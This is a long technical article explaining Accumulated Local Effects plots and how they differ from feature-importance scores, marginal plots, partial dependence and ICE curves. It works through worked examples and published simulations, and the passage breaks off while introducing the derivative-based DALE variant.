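# Accumulated Local Effects and Feature-Importance Methods: What Each Explains About a Model

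## What does a feature-effect curve show that an importance score leaves out?

Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) is a feature-effect method. It draws a curve showing how a trained machine-learning model's predictions change, on average, as one input changes. The input is on the horizontal axis and the change in the prediction is on the vertical axis. Feature-importance methods instead give each input a single number for how much it matters to the model. Analysts commonly get these numbers from permutation importance, SHAP and LIME, though researchers disagree about whether SHAP and LIME are importance methods.

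### Models and their explanation

A feature, also called a predictor, is one input variable of a model, such as age or temperature. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 270 patients as its running example. Each record contains 13 features, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a stress test, and shows whether the patient has heart disease, which is the outcome to predict. Records with known outcomes are training data. A learning algorithm uses them to find a function f that turns a patient's feature values into a prediction, and f can then be applied to new patients whose outcomes are unknown. The paper calls f the model, as distinct from the algorithm that found it. A loss function measures how far predictions are from outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is the squared difference, and its average over many observations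 is the mean squared error.

In a linear regression, the reader can inspect f directly because each feature has one coefficient, whose sign gives the direction of the feature's effect and whose size gives the amount. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, doesn't have one coefficient per feature, and neither does a neural network. These models are black boxes in the sense that it is easy to compute a prediction but nearly impossible to read off how age affects it.

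Model-agnostic methods get around this by not using the model's internals. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's 2025 textbook on the subject, describes how they work: they take a sample of data, change something in it, collect the model's new predictions and aggregate them. The same procedure therefore works for a random forest and a neural network. Local methods explain a single prediction, such as why the model gave a patient a high risk, while global methods describe the model's average behaviour over a dataset. ALE is a global method despite its name. The "local" refers to the change in one observation's prediction when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

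Correlation and interaction both cause problems for these methods, and they are easy to confuse. Correlation is a property of the data, whereas interaction is a property of the function f. Two features are correlated when their values tend to move together, as month and temperature do. They interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. In the model f = x₁x₂, raising x₁ raises the prediction when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative, whether or not the two are correlated in the data.

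A model without interactions is additive. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write it as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D),

where β₀ is a constant, D is the number of features and each f_j is a function of one feature alone. A plot of f_j then shows everything that feature j does to the prediction, up to a vertical shift, since adding a constant to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. Additive models are therefore good test cases, because in them an effect curve has a known right answer.

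### Two questions about one feature

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of global explanation. Feature effects show how a change in a feature changes the predicted outcome, while feature importance ranks the features by how relevant they were for the prediction. *midr* (2025) defines importance methods as those that output one real-valued score per feature. Analysts often draw these scores as a bar chart.

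*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the research question they answer. Importance scores show which variables matter most to the model, while partial dependence, an older kind of effect curve, shows how changing one variable affects predicted risk across patients. According to the primer, importance scores leave out the direction of the association, the values at which a feature starts to matter, and interactions.

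*Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) defines importance as how much a feature contributes to the model's predictive performance, regardless of the shape or direction of its effect. The score omits direction by design, so it is a mistake to infer one from it.

### Three models with one score

A small calculation shows exactly what an importance score leaves out. A single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and three models each predict their own outcome without error: f = x, f = −x and f = 1.936x². The constant 1.936 (the square root of 3.75) gives all three the same variance, 1/3.

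Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after someone shuffles one feature's values among the observations. Before the shuffle, the mean squared error of each of the three models is zero. Afterwards, each observation has a value x′ from another observation, and the error is the average of (f(x) − f(x′))². For two independent draws, that average is twice the variance of f(x), or 2/3 for each model. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved more generally that when the outcome follows an additive model plus noise that averages zero, the permutation importance of feature j equals twice the variance of f_j.

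| Model | Prediction at x = −1 | at x = 0 | at x = 1 | Variance | Rise in error after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| f = −x | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| f = 1.936x² | 1.936 | 0 | 1.936 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The three curves show differences that nobody could work out from the shared score of 2/3. The first curve is a rising straight line, the second is a falling straight line, and the third is a U. When x goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the first prediction rises by 0.1, the second falls by 0.1, and the third rises by about 0.21. When x goes from −0.5 to −0.4, the first two predictions change by the same amounts as before, but the third falls by about 0.17.

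The models would also score almost the same without squared error. If the score were the average absolute distance of the predictions from their mean, the two straight lines would each get 0.5 and the U-shaped model would get 0.497. Any score that measures only the spread of the predictions must give f = x and f = −x the same value, because their predictions have the same distribution.

Scores taken from simpler models can lose the sign too. In their worked example, Padmanabhan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to heart-disease data and plotted each variable's importance as the norm of its standardised coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares). A coefficient of 0.8 and one of −0.8 produce the same bar, so the chart omits the direction of the effect, which the coefficients show.

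A feature-effect curve shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, which can matter more than how important the feature is. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a case that Rich Caruana and others reported in 2015, in which a medical risk model had learned that patients with asthma face a lower risk of complications. These patients fared better in the data because doctors treated them aggressively, but the model did not account for that treatment. A high importance score for asthma would probably not have raised concern, since doctors expect asthma to matter. An effect plot would have shown that the model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, when doctors would expect higher risk.

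The shape of a feature's effect can be as informative as its sign. Apley and Zhu (2020), in *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in black box supervised learning models*, trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the time of day, the weather and other features. Their ALE curve for the hour of the day peaks at about eight in the morning, drops to moderate levels around midday and peaks again between five and six in the evening, a pattern that reflects commuting. An importance score could show that the hour matters a great deal, but that is much less useful to somebody deciding when to restock the docking stations.

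### What the curve leaves undone

An analyst with two hundred features has two hundred curves, and to rank them must decide how to measure the size of a curve. Zhang and colleagues describe two measures from work on additive neural networks. One research group scores a feature by the mean absolute deviation of its curve from the curve's average over the training data; another uses the curve's variance over those data. Both measures are reasonable, but they can rank the same features differently.

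In an additive model with two features, the first might contribute x₁, where x₁ is again spread evenly between −1 and 1. The second might contribute nothing for 98 per cent of observations and add 5 to the prediction for the remaining 2 per cent, as a rare but serious diagnosis could.

| Way of summarising the curve | Straight line x₁ | Rare jump of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.50 | 0.20 |

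The rare jump is the more important feature by variance, because squaring gives extra weight to the few observations with very large effects. By mean absolute deviation, the straight line is much more important. The curves are the same in both rows, and they can't show which ranking is right, because that depends on whether the analyst cares more about rare large changes or common moderate ones. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes variance as the convention for additive models. A result from Gregorutti and colleagues implies that permutation importance with squared error gives the same order as variance.

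Zhu and Apley distinguish a feature's main effect, which is its average effect by itself, from its total effect, which also includes its interactions with other features. They want a feature's total-effect score to be at least as large as its main-effect score, and equal to it only when the model is additive in that feature. A single-feature ALE curve shows the main effect, so no measure of the curve's size fully captures the feature's importance if that feature interacts with others.

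No summary of an effect curve can measure how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy. As Casalicchio and colleagues point out, an effect method needs only the model's predictions, while a measure of importance for performance also needs the true outcomes. Suppose a model predicts f = x but the outcome is noise unrelated to x. The effect curve still rises steadily from −1 to 1, which correctly describes the model's behavior. Permutation importance is zero on average, because the predictions are equally useless before and after x is shuffled. The curve shows an analyst what the model does with x, but deciding whether x is worth the cost of collecting requires a measure tied to accuracy. Even then, permutation importance applies only to the model already trained, since it involves no retraining that would let other features take over.

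### Where ALE comes from

Importance scores and effect curves were both well established before ALE. In 2001, Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance as part of the random forest, and Jerome Friedman published partial dependence, which sets a feature to a chosen value for every observation and averages the predictions. Partial dependence became the most popular way to plot a feature's effect. Daniel Apley circulated the first version of the ALE paper as sole author in 2016, and the version he wrote with Jingyu Zhu appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* in 2020.

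Apley and Zhu proposed ALE as a replacement for partial dependence, not for importance scores. They argued that partial dependence becomes unreliable when features are correlated, because it uses the model's predictions at combinations of values far from anything in the training data, such as a January day at 35 degrees. Zhu and Apley addressed how to rank features later, in their December 2025 paper, which builds scores from the same small local changes that make up an ALE curve.

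## Why can't we just average the model's predictions at each feature value?

The most direct way to draw a feature's effect is to take the observations whose value is near 0.3, average the model's predictions for them, do the same near 0.4 and so on, and join the averages with a line. Apley and Zhu call the result a marginal plot, or M plot. For a model with two features, its height at x₁ is

E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁],

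the average prediction among observations whose first feature equals x₁. Capital letters stand for features that vary across the data, and small letters for particular values. Every prediction in this average belongs to a real observation, which is the M plot's great advantage. Its weakness is that observations with different values of x₁ usually differ in other ways too.

### How the M plot mixes two effects

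Apley and Zhu use the model f = x₁ + x₂², where both features run from about 0 to 1 and x₂ stays close to x₁. Observations with x₁ = 0.3 have an x₂ of about 0.3, so their average prediction is about 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39. At x₁ = 0.8 the average is about 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The M plot therefore rises by about 1.05 between the two values, although x₁ contributes only 0.5. The other 0.55 comes from x₂², because x₂ rises with x₁.

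Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias when it occurs in regression. Suppose an outcome equals β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and x₂ rises on average by δ for each unit of x₁. A regression of the outcome on x₁ alone then has a slope of β₁ + β₂δ instead of β₁. More data won't shrink the extra term β₂δ, which is zero only if x₂ has no effect or doesn't change on average with x₁.

An M plot can even show an effect for a feature the model doesn't use (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*). If the model in the example were f = x₂² alone, the M plot for x₁ would still rise by 0.55.

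Correlation can also reverse the plot's direction. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) uses f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. At x₂ = 50, the M plot for x₂ rises by about 2.7 per unit when the features have a correlation of 0.9 and falls by about 1.7 per unit when the correlation is −0.9, even though f is the same. Grömping knew of no scientific recommendation to use M plots to assess effects.

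The M plot is the right choice for an insurer who wants the average predicted cost of its 60-year-old customers. It averages the predictions for those customers, so the result includes the influence of whatever else tends to come with being 60 and should not be read as the effect of age.

### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, considered this kind of average and rejected it for the same reason. He proposed partial dependence instead, which for two features is

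E[f(x₁, X₂)] = ∫ p₂(x₂) f(x₁, x₂) dx₂,

where p₂ is the distribution of x₂ in the whole dataset, regardless of x₁. With n observations, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂),

where xᵢ₂ is the second feature of observation i. To get the curve's height at 0.3, the analyst overwrites x₁ with 0.3 in every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the model's n predictions. Repeating this for other values gives the curve.

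Five observations are enough to show the difference from the M plot. To keep the arithmetic short, we set x₂ equal to x₁ in each and compute the predictions from the exact function f = x₁ + x₂².

| Observation (x₁, x₂) | Prediction with x₁ set to 0.3 | Prediction with x₁ set to 0.8 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
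| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.94 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.11 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Partial dependence: average of all five | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| M plot: only the observation that already has this x₁ | 0.39 | 1.44 | 1.05 |

Partial dependence recovers the correct rise of 0.5 because the averages at 0.3 and 0.8 use the same five values of x₂, so their contribution cancels when the two are compared. In the M plot, the comparison also includes the change in x₂ from 0.3 to 0.8.

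Partial dependence recovers the shape of a feature's effect in any additive model, whatever the correlation between features. Friedman also showed that when f is a product of one function of the feature and another function of everything else, partial dependence recovers the shape up to a constant factor, though the constant can be zero. In Grömping's model, which has an interaction, the partial dependence curve for x₂ is 210 + 0.5x₂ whether the correlation is −0.9, 0 or 0.9.

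### One line per observation

Each row of the table gives two points on an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one observation's prediction would change if one feature took other values and the rest stayed fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE plots, which draw a separate curve for every observation. Partial dependence is the average of all the curves.

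In an additive model the ICE lines are parallel, as in the table. Lines with different shapes reveal an interaction, which the average can hide. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome in which x₂ had a slope of −5 when a third feature was negative and +5 otherwise. About half the observations fell in each group, so the partial dependence curve of their fitted model was nearly flat, while the ICE lines clearly rose or fell.

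They found the same pattern in a clinical trial that gave 156 patients with depression either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot showed no difference between the treatments. The individual lines showed predicted differences of up to three points in either direction on the Hamilton depression scale, enough to matter clinically. The model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

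### Predictions where there are no data

Setting x₁ to 0.3 in the last observation of the table produces the point (0.3, 0.9). The table gives the correct prediction there, 1.11, because it uses the exact function. A model trained on data has to extrapolate, since its training data contain no similar points. In Apley and Zhu's version of the example, the difference between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so this point's gap of 0.6 is more than eight standard deviations. At x₁ = 0.3, roughly 70 per cent of the x₂ values in the partial dependence estimate are more than two standard deviations away from x₁.

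Grömping separates two complaints that critics make about these points. The first is that some combinations of feature values are implausible or impossible. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilograms. The second, which Grömping considers more important, is that a flexible model may predict badly at any combination missing from its training data, even a meaningful one.

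Both problems arise for models that infer an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives the example of brightness at 4.3 micrometres, which is very high only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where brightness at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres is also high. Raising the 4.3 value alone creates a spectrum that no atmosphere could produce, and the model may respond to it differently than it would to a physically possible change.

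How badly a model extrapolates depends on its type. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training observations in each box. If one corner of a leaf is empty, the prediction there comes from data elsewhere in the leaf. In the running example, the correct value at (0.3, 0.9) is 1.11. A leaf covering every point with x₂ above 0.8 would predict about 1.7 there, because its training data lie near (0.9, 0.9), while a leaf covering x₁ from 0.25 to 0.35 would predict about 0.4.

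Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, observed this borrowing in random forests. They simulated an outcome that depended only on x₁, and gave x₁ a correlation of 0.9 with an irrelevant feature, x₂. Where there was training data, the forest's predictions varied more or less with x₁ alone, but in the corners of the feature space without training data, they also varied with x₂.

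Hooker and Mentch found a different problem with neural networks in the same experiment. They trained 100 networks, whose predictions disagreed much more away from the data. Training penalises a network for errors on the training observations, so networks that agree closely there can still differ widely elsewhere. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the difference, because test observations normally come from the same region as the training data. In simulations, Apley and Zhu found misleading partial dependence curves for both a tree and neural networks.

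A linear model can be much safer. Hooker and Mentch prove that its partial dependence curve is a straight line whose slope is exactly the fitted coefficient, however strong the correlation. If the equation has the correct form, such as β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂² in the running example, the relationship estimated near the data also holds far from it. Grömping cautions that strong correlation can make it impossible to choose between competing equations, even for a linear model. For example, x₁ + x₂² and x₂ + x₂² give nearly the same predictions wherever x₂ is close to x₁, but at (0.3, 0.9) they give 1.11 and 1.71.

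Contrary to a common claim, the definition of partial dependence doesn't require independent features, as Grömping's unchanged curve shows. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, states that both methods assume independence and that correlation leads to "absurd data points". The warning about correlation is useful because, when features are correlated, the estimate relies on predictions from the parts of the fitted model that the data constrained least. Molnar and colleagues note that someone who wants to know how a model behaves outside its training data may want those predictions.

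### When partial dependence works well

Partial dependence is easy to program and explain because it is a plain average of predictions. According to Molnar's chapter, lay people usually grasp it quickly, and when the feature is uncorrelated with the others, the curve perfectly represents the feature's average influence on the prediction. Its main practical drawback is computing time. A curve with 50 points and 10,000 observations takes 500,000 predictions, although using a random sample of the rows reduces that number.

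Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give a more formal argument in its favour. For each observation, they add up the values of the partial dependence curves at its feature values and check how closely the sum matches the model's prediction. They prove that when features are independent, no other sum of single-feature curves has a smaller mean squared error. Any remaining error is due to interactions between features.

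When features are correlated, the result depends on the model. Selbæk and Hammer simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of features and measured how much of the variation in each model's predictions the summed curves reproduced (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Model | R² of the summed partial dependence curves |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.905 |
| Gradient boosting (a sum of many small trees) | 0.885 |
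| Support vector machine (a smooth model) | 0.623 |
| Neural network | 0.541 |

Selbæk and Hammer suggest an explanation, which they did not test: a tree's predictions can't go beyond the averages in its leaves, while smooth models can return inflated values far from the data. The good scores for trees don't contradict Hooker and Mentch, because Selbæk and Hammer compare the curves with the model's own predictions at realistic points, whereas Hooker and Mentch compare the model with the process that generated the data. A forest's curves can summarise the forest well and still misrepresent that process.

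On 13 real datasets, the average R² was 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.71 for ALE, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So correlation alone does not justify discarding a partial dependence plot, at least when the goal is to summarise the model. Selbæk and Hammer also offer a check, in which the analyst multiplies each curve by a fitted coefficient and sees whether the sum reproduces new predictions better. This rescaling gains essentially nothing when features are independent, but it improved R² by about 1 to 2 per cent at a correlation of 0.3 and by 4 to 59 per cent at 0.85, depending on the model.

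### Keeping only the realistic predictions

ICE plots can show where a model is extrapolating. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each line at the observation's actual value, so long stretches without dots show where the model had no data. In a neural network that predicted the quality of white wines, the lines for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose and then turned upwards. The upward part had no dots, so it was an extrapolation. But the dots can't show whether an extrapolation is wrong. In one of the group's simulations, a random forest continued a curve into an empty region with roughly the correct shape.

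Hooker and Mentch warn that cutting each line down to the part near its dot and averaging what remains could be strongly misleading, because it attributes changes caused by x₂ to x₁. In the table, only the line for (0.3, 0.3) remains near x₁ = 0.3, at a height of 0.39, and only the line for (0.8, 0.8) remains near x₁ = 0.8, at 1.44. The average therefore rises by 1.05, the same as in the M plot, even though each shortened line still has the correct slope, rising by 0.1 when x₁ rises by 0.1. The error comes entirely from comparing the heights of lines that belong to different observations.

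## How is an ALE curve computed?

The shortened ICE lines have the right slopes but the wrong heights, and ALE uses only the slopes. At each value of the feature, ALE takes the observations whose actual values are close to it, calculates how steeply their predictions rise or fall as the feature changes, and averages the slopes. It then adds up these averages from left to right to get the curve. In the five-observation table above, every line has a slope of 1, so the curve rises by the correct 0.5 between 0.3 and 0.8.

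### The definition

For a smooth model with two features, Apley and Zhu first define an uncentred curve,

g(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f(X₁, X₂)/∂X₁ | X₁ = z] dz,

where z runs from the bottom of the feature's range up to x₁. The partial derivative inside the brackets is the local effect, expressed as a rate of change. The conditional expectation averages this rate over the observations whose first feature equals z. The integral then accumulates the averages. The last step subtracts a constant,

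f_ALE(x₁) = g(x₁) − E[g(X₁)],

so that the finished curve averages zero over the data. With more than two features, X₂ stands for all the others together.

ALE and the M plot average over the same observations. The M plot averages their predictions, while ALE averages their slopes.

*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives an example that is easy to work out by hand. The feature x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x₂ always equals x₁, and the model predicts 1 − x₁ − x₂ when the two features sum to at most 1, and 0 otherwise. For an observation at x₁ = 0.3, the sum is 0.6, so the model's slope in x₁ is −1. At x₁ = 0.7, the sum is 1.4 and the model is flat. The ALE curve therefore falls with a slope of −1 up to 0.5 and is level after that. The M plot falls twice as fast up to 0.5, because x₂ increases with x₁. Partial dependence gives (1 − x₁)²/2, which keeps falling all the way to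 1, because it averages in points such as (0.7, 0.1), where the model slopes downwards but there are no data.

Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful slopes because their predictions are constant inside each leaf and jump at the boundaries. Apley and Zhu's general definition therefore replaces the derivative with the change in prediction across a narrow interval, and takes the limit as the intervals shrink. They prove that, with finitely many jumps and under some technical conditions, this limit equals the integral of the slopes plus the average size of each jump along the way. For a tree, only the jumps contribute, so the ALE curve is a step function.

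### The estimator

With real data the intervals can't shrink to nothing, so the analyst settles on some number K of them and proceeds as follows.

1. Cut the feature's observed range into K intervals. Apley and Zhu put the edges at quantiles, which gives each interval about the same number of observations and makes the intervals narrow where the data are dense.
2. For every observation, get two predictions from the model, one with the feature set to the left edge of the observation's own interval and one with it set to the right edge. All other features keep their observed values.
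3. Subtract the left prediction from the right one.
4. Average these differences within each interval.
5. Add up the averages, starting from the leftmost interval.
6. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the n observations.

In symbols, the curve before the last step is

ĝ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ)].

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ observations in interval k. Interval k has edges zₖ₋₁ and zₖ, and xᵢ here stands for observation i's values on all the other features.

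The model still has to predict at artificial points, but each lies within one interval width of a real observation. Wider intervals can put these points further from real observations, while narrower ones leave fewer observations to average. Apley and Zhu prove that, under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the ALE curve as defined when the sample grows and the intervals become finer.

### Why differencing removes the other features

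The M plot of f = x₁ + x₂² went wrong because x₂ rises with x₁. For a single observation in the ALE estimator, the difference between its two predictions is

(zₖ + xᵢ₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + xᵢ₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁.

Both predictions are for the same observation, so both contain the same x₂², which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference therefore doesn't depend on the size of x₂ or on how x₂ changes from one interval to the next. Apley and Zhu compare this to the paired designs statisticians use to block out nuisance factors. For example, a medical researcher might measure each patient's blood pressure before and after a treatment instead of comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

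The cancellation works in any additive model. Every observation in interval k has the same difference, f_j(zₖ) − f_j(zₖ₋₁), and summing these differences across intervals gives f_j up to a constant. Apley and Zhu call this additive recovery. It holds however strongly the features are correlated, and at the interval edges the estimate is exact even with a single observation per interval.

Seldon's *ALE*, a documentation page for the software library Alibi, uses the example f = 3x₁ + 2x₂². The slope is 3 for the first feature and 4x₂ for the second. Integrating and centring these slopes gives the ALE curves 3x₁ − 3E[X₁] and 2x₂² − 2E[X₂²]. Adding the two curves and the average prediction gives f exactly, as it does for every additive model.

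Partial dependence has this property too, so any accuracy advantage ALE has for an additive model comes only from needing fewer predictions where the fitted model is unreliable. For products, ALE's guarantee is weaker than partial dependence's because it holds only when the feature is independent of the others.

### A worked example with an interaction

In the model f = x₁x₂, the other feature doesn't cancel. Moving x₁ from one edge of an interval to the other changes the prediction by (zₖ − zₖ₋₁)x₂, so the size of each difference depends on x₂. In the six observations below, x₂ tends to rise with x₁. The intervals are (0, 1], (1, 2] and (2, 3], which use round numbers instead of exact quantiles to keep the arithmetic simple.

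| Observation (x₁, x₂) | Prediction at left edge | Prediction at right edge | Difference | Interval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1.3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1.7, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (2.2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| (2.9, 4) | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The curve starts at 0 and rises by each interval's average in turn, to 0.5, 2 and 5. To centre it, Apley and Zhu's formula gives every observation the accumulated value at the right edge of its interval. Two observations get 0.5, two get 2 and two get 5, so their mean, 2.5, is subtracted from the whole curve.

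| x₁ | Accumulated ALE | Centred ALE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The ALE curve gets steeper to the right, while partial dependence is a straight line. Partial dependence uses the average of all six x₂ values at every point along the axis, so its slope is always 1.67. ALE uses only the x₂ values of the observations in each interval, which average 0.5 in the leftmost interval and 3 in the rightmost. Both curves rise by 5 in total only because the intervals have equal widths and equal numbers of observations.

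The two methods disagree because they measure different things. Partial dependence shows the average change in the prediction if every observation, including (0.4, 0), took each value of x₁ in turn. ALE shows how predictions respond to x₁ among the observations already near each value. Extrapolation doesn't cause the disagreement, since every prediction comes from the exact function.

Apley and Zhu analyse the same model for two features that follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ. Observations with x₁ = z have an average x₂ of ρz, so the average slope at z is ρz. Integrating and centring gives an ALE curve of ½ρ(x₁² − 1), a parabola. Partial dependence is zero everywhere because x₂ averages zero over the whole dataset. The M plot is ρx₁², twice as steep as ALE at every point, because it also includes the effect of x₂ changing with x₁.

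Which curve is better here is debatable. Only the parabola shows that, with a large positive ρ, raising x₁ raises the prediction for most observations on the right and lowers it for most on the left. On the other hand, someone who knows the formula might say that x₁ has no effect of its own, only one that depends on x₂. Apley and Zhu lean towards the parabola but regard the debate as largely academic, because nobody should interpret a single-feature curve alone when interactions are strong. They define a two-feature version of ALE for such cases.

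### Reading the vertical axis

Zero on a centred ALE plot marks the feature's average contribution over the data. It doesn't mean the prediction is zero or that the feature has no effect there. In Seldon's example, the curve for x₁ crosses zero at about x₁ = 0.45 and reaches 0.75 at x₁ = 0.7, so the feature contributes 0.75 more to a prediction at 0.7 than it does on average. The steepness of the curve at any point shows how strongly the prediction responds to the feature there, and a level stretch means the average response is zero.

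Centring only moves the whole curve up or down. If the analyst in the worked example joined the edges with straight lines and averaged the curve at the observations' exact positions, the constant would be 1.73 instead of 2.5, but the difference between any two points would not change. Some analysts add the average prediction back. Apley and Zhu do this for the bicycle data so that the axis shows rentals per hour.

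Apley and Zhu recommend reading the curve as a series of local effects, each valid for the observations in its interval, which the method joins up to make the overall shape easier to see. When features are highly correlated, they warn against reading it as the path that one observation's prediction would follow if its feature moved across the whole range while the others stayed fixed. The warning applies even if the model is additive, because the move would take the observation far outside the data, where nobody knows what the real outcome would be. With interactions, the curve may not describe any observation's path. In the worked example, it rises by 5 between 0 and 3, but the six observations' own predictions would rise by 0, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 12 over that range.

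An ALE curve is measured in the units of the model's output. If the model predicts whether something will happen, the output may be a probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the choice can change the curve's shape. A rise of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds. A rise of 1 increases a probability from 1.8 per cent to 4.7 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 73 per cent. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds but not in probability, so additive recovery applies only to the log-odds plot.

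Survival models work in a similar way. *BRP-GABLE* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds predictions out of threshold rules and applies it to patients' overall survival with a Cox model. Such a model predicts the logarithm of the relative hazard, where the hazard is the rate of death among patients who are still alive. The paper's ALE curves use 20 quantile intervals and show each feature's centred contribution to this logarithm, so a difference of 0.69 between two points on a curve corresponds to a doubling of the hazard. If the feature interacts with others, this doubling is an average on the logarithmic scale, and individual patients' ratios will vary around it. The curves are drawn only between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each feature, so that a few extreme patients don't dominate the plot.

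### Simulations with a known answer

Apley and Zhu compared ALE with partial dependence on the running example. They drew 200 observations along the line x₂ = x₁ and added a little random noise to each feature, which left a correlation of about 0.97 between the two. The outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂², so the true effects are a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. They then fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, a size they chose by cross-validation, which tests a model on observations held out of its training.

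The ALE curves for both features were close to the truth. Partial dependence was much too high at small values of x₁, around 0.2, because the tree had greatly overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where x₁ is small and x₂ is large. It was much too low at small values of x₂. The M plots for x₁ and x₂ were nearly identical.

In their second simulation, Apley and Zhu added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and replaced the tree with a neural network of ten hidden units. They repeated this 50 times, each time generating 200 new observations and fitting a new network. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola in all 50 runs. Many of the partial dependence curves were so far off that Apley and Zhu considered them of little use for understanding the effects. Yet the networks predicted almost as well as was possible given the noise, with a cross-validated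 R² between 0.965 and 0.975 and a theoretical limit of about 0.972.

The simulations show that partial dependence can fail badly for a model that passes every ordinary accuracy test. They also favour ALE about as much as a test can, because the true function is additive, there are only two features, and the correlation is extreme. Apley and Zhu compared the curves by eye and gave no measure of error. Their results don't show how much the choice of method matters at moderate correlations, and on the 13 real datasets of Selbæk and Hammer the two methods summarised models about equally well.

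ALE and partial dependence disagree on the bicycle data, which are real rental records. Apley and Zhu trained a network on 11 features and 17,393 hours of these records. Its ALE curve for "feeling" temperature, which takes account of humidity and breeze, rises up to about 26 degrees Celsius and then falls. The partial dependence curve for the same network keeps rising past 40 degrees. Nobody knows the true curve, but the ALE curve is more plausible because people probably rent fewer bicycles in extreme heat. Neither plot shows the full response to a hot day, because the network also uses measured air temperature, a separate feature that nearly duplicates "feeling" temperature.

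### Computing time

An ALE curve for n observations takes 2n predictions, two per observation, regardless of the number of intervals. A partial dependence curve with K points takes Kn predictions, which is 25 times as many when K = 50. For two features, ALE takes 4n predictions and partial dependence takes K²n, which is 625 times as many at the same K.

On a Windows laptop, with the bicycle data and K = 100, Apley and Zhu's software took less than one second for each single-feature ALE plot and about five seconds for each partial dependence plot. For a pair of features, the ALE plot took less than one second and the partial dependence plot took about eight minutes.

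Four seconds is little reason to prefer one method, but the difference becomes important for slow models, datasets with hundreds of features and plots of feature pairs. It also grows with the number of observations, n. If the analyst adds intervals in proportion to n, computing time grows in proportion to n for ALE and n² for partial dependence. Trees are a partial exception, because Friedman devised a shortcut that computes partial dependence from the tree's structure. Apley and Zhu doubted that it could be adapted to ALE.

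### DALE, the version with derivatives

The standard estimator measures slopes by comparing two predictions, which works for any model. When the model is differentiable, software can compute each slope directly. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou based Differential Accumulated Local Effects (DALE) on this idea. For each observation, DALE takes the derivative of the prediction with respect to the feature at the observation's actual position. It averages the derivatives within each interval, multiplies by the interval's width Δx, and accumulates:

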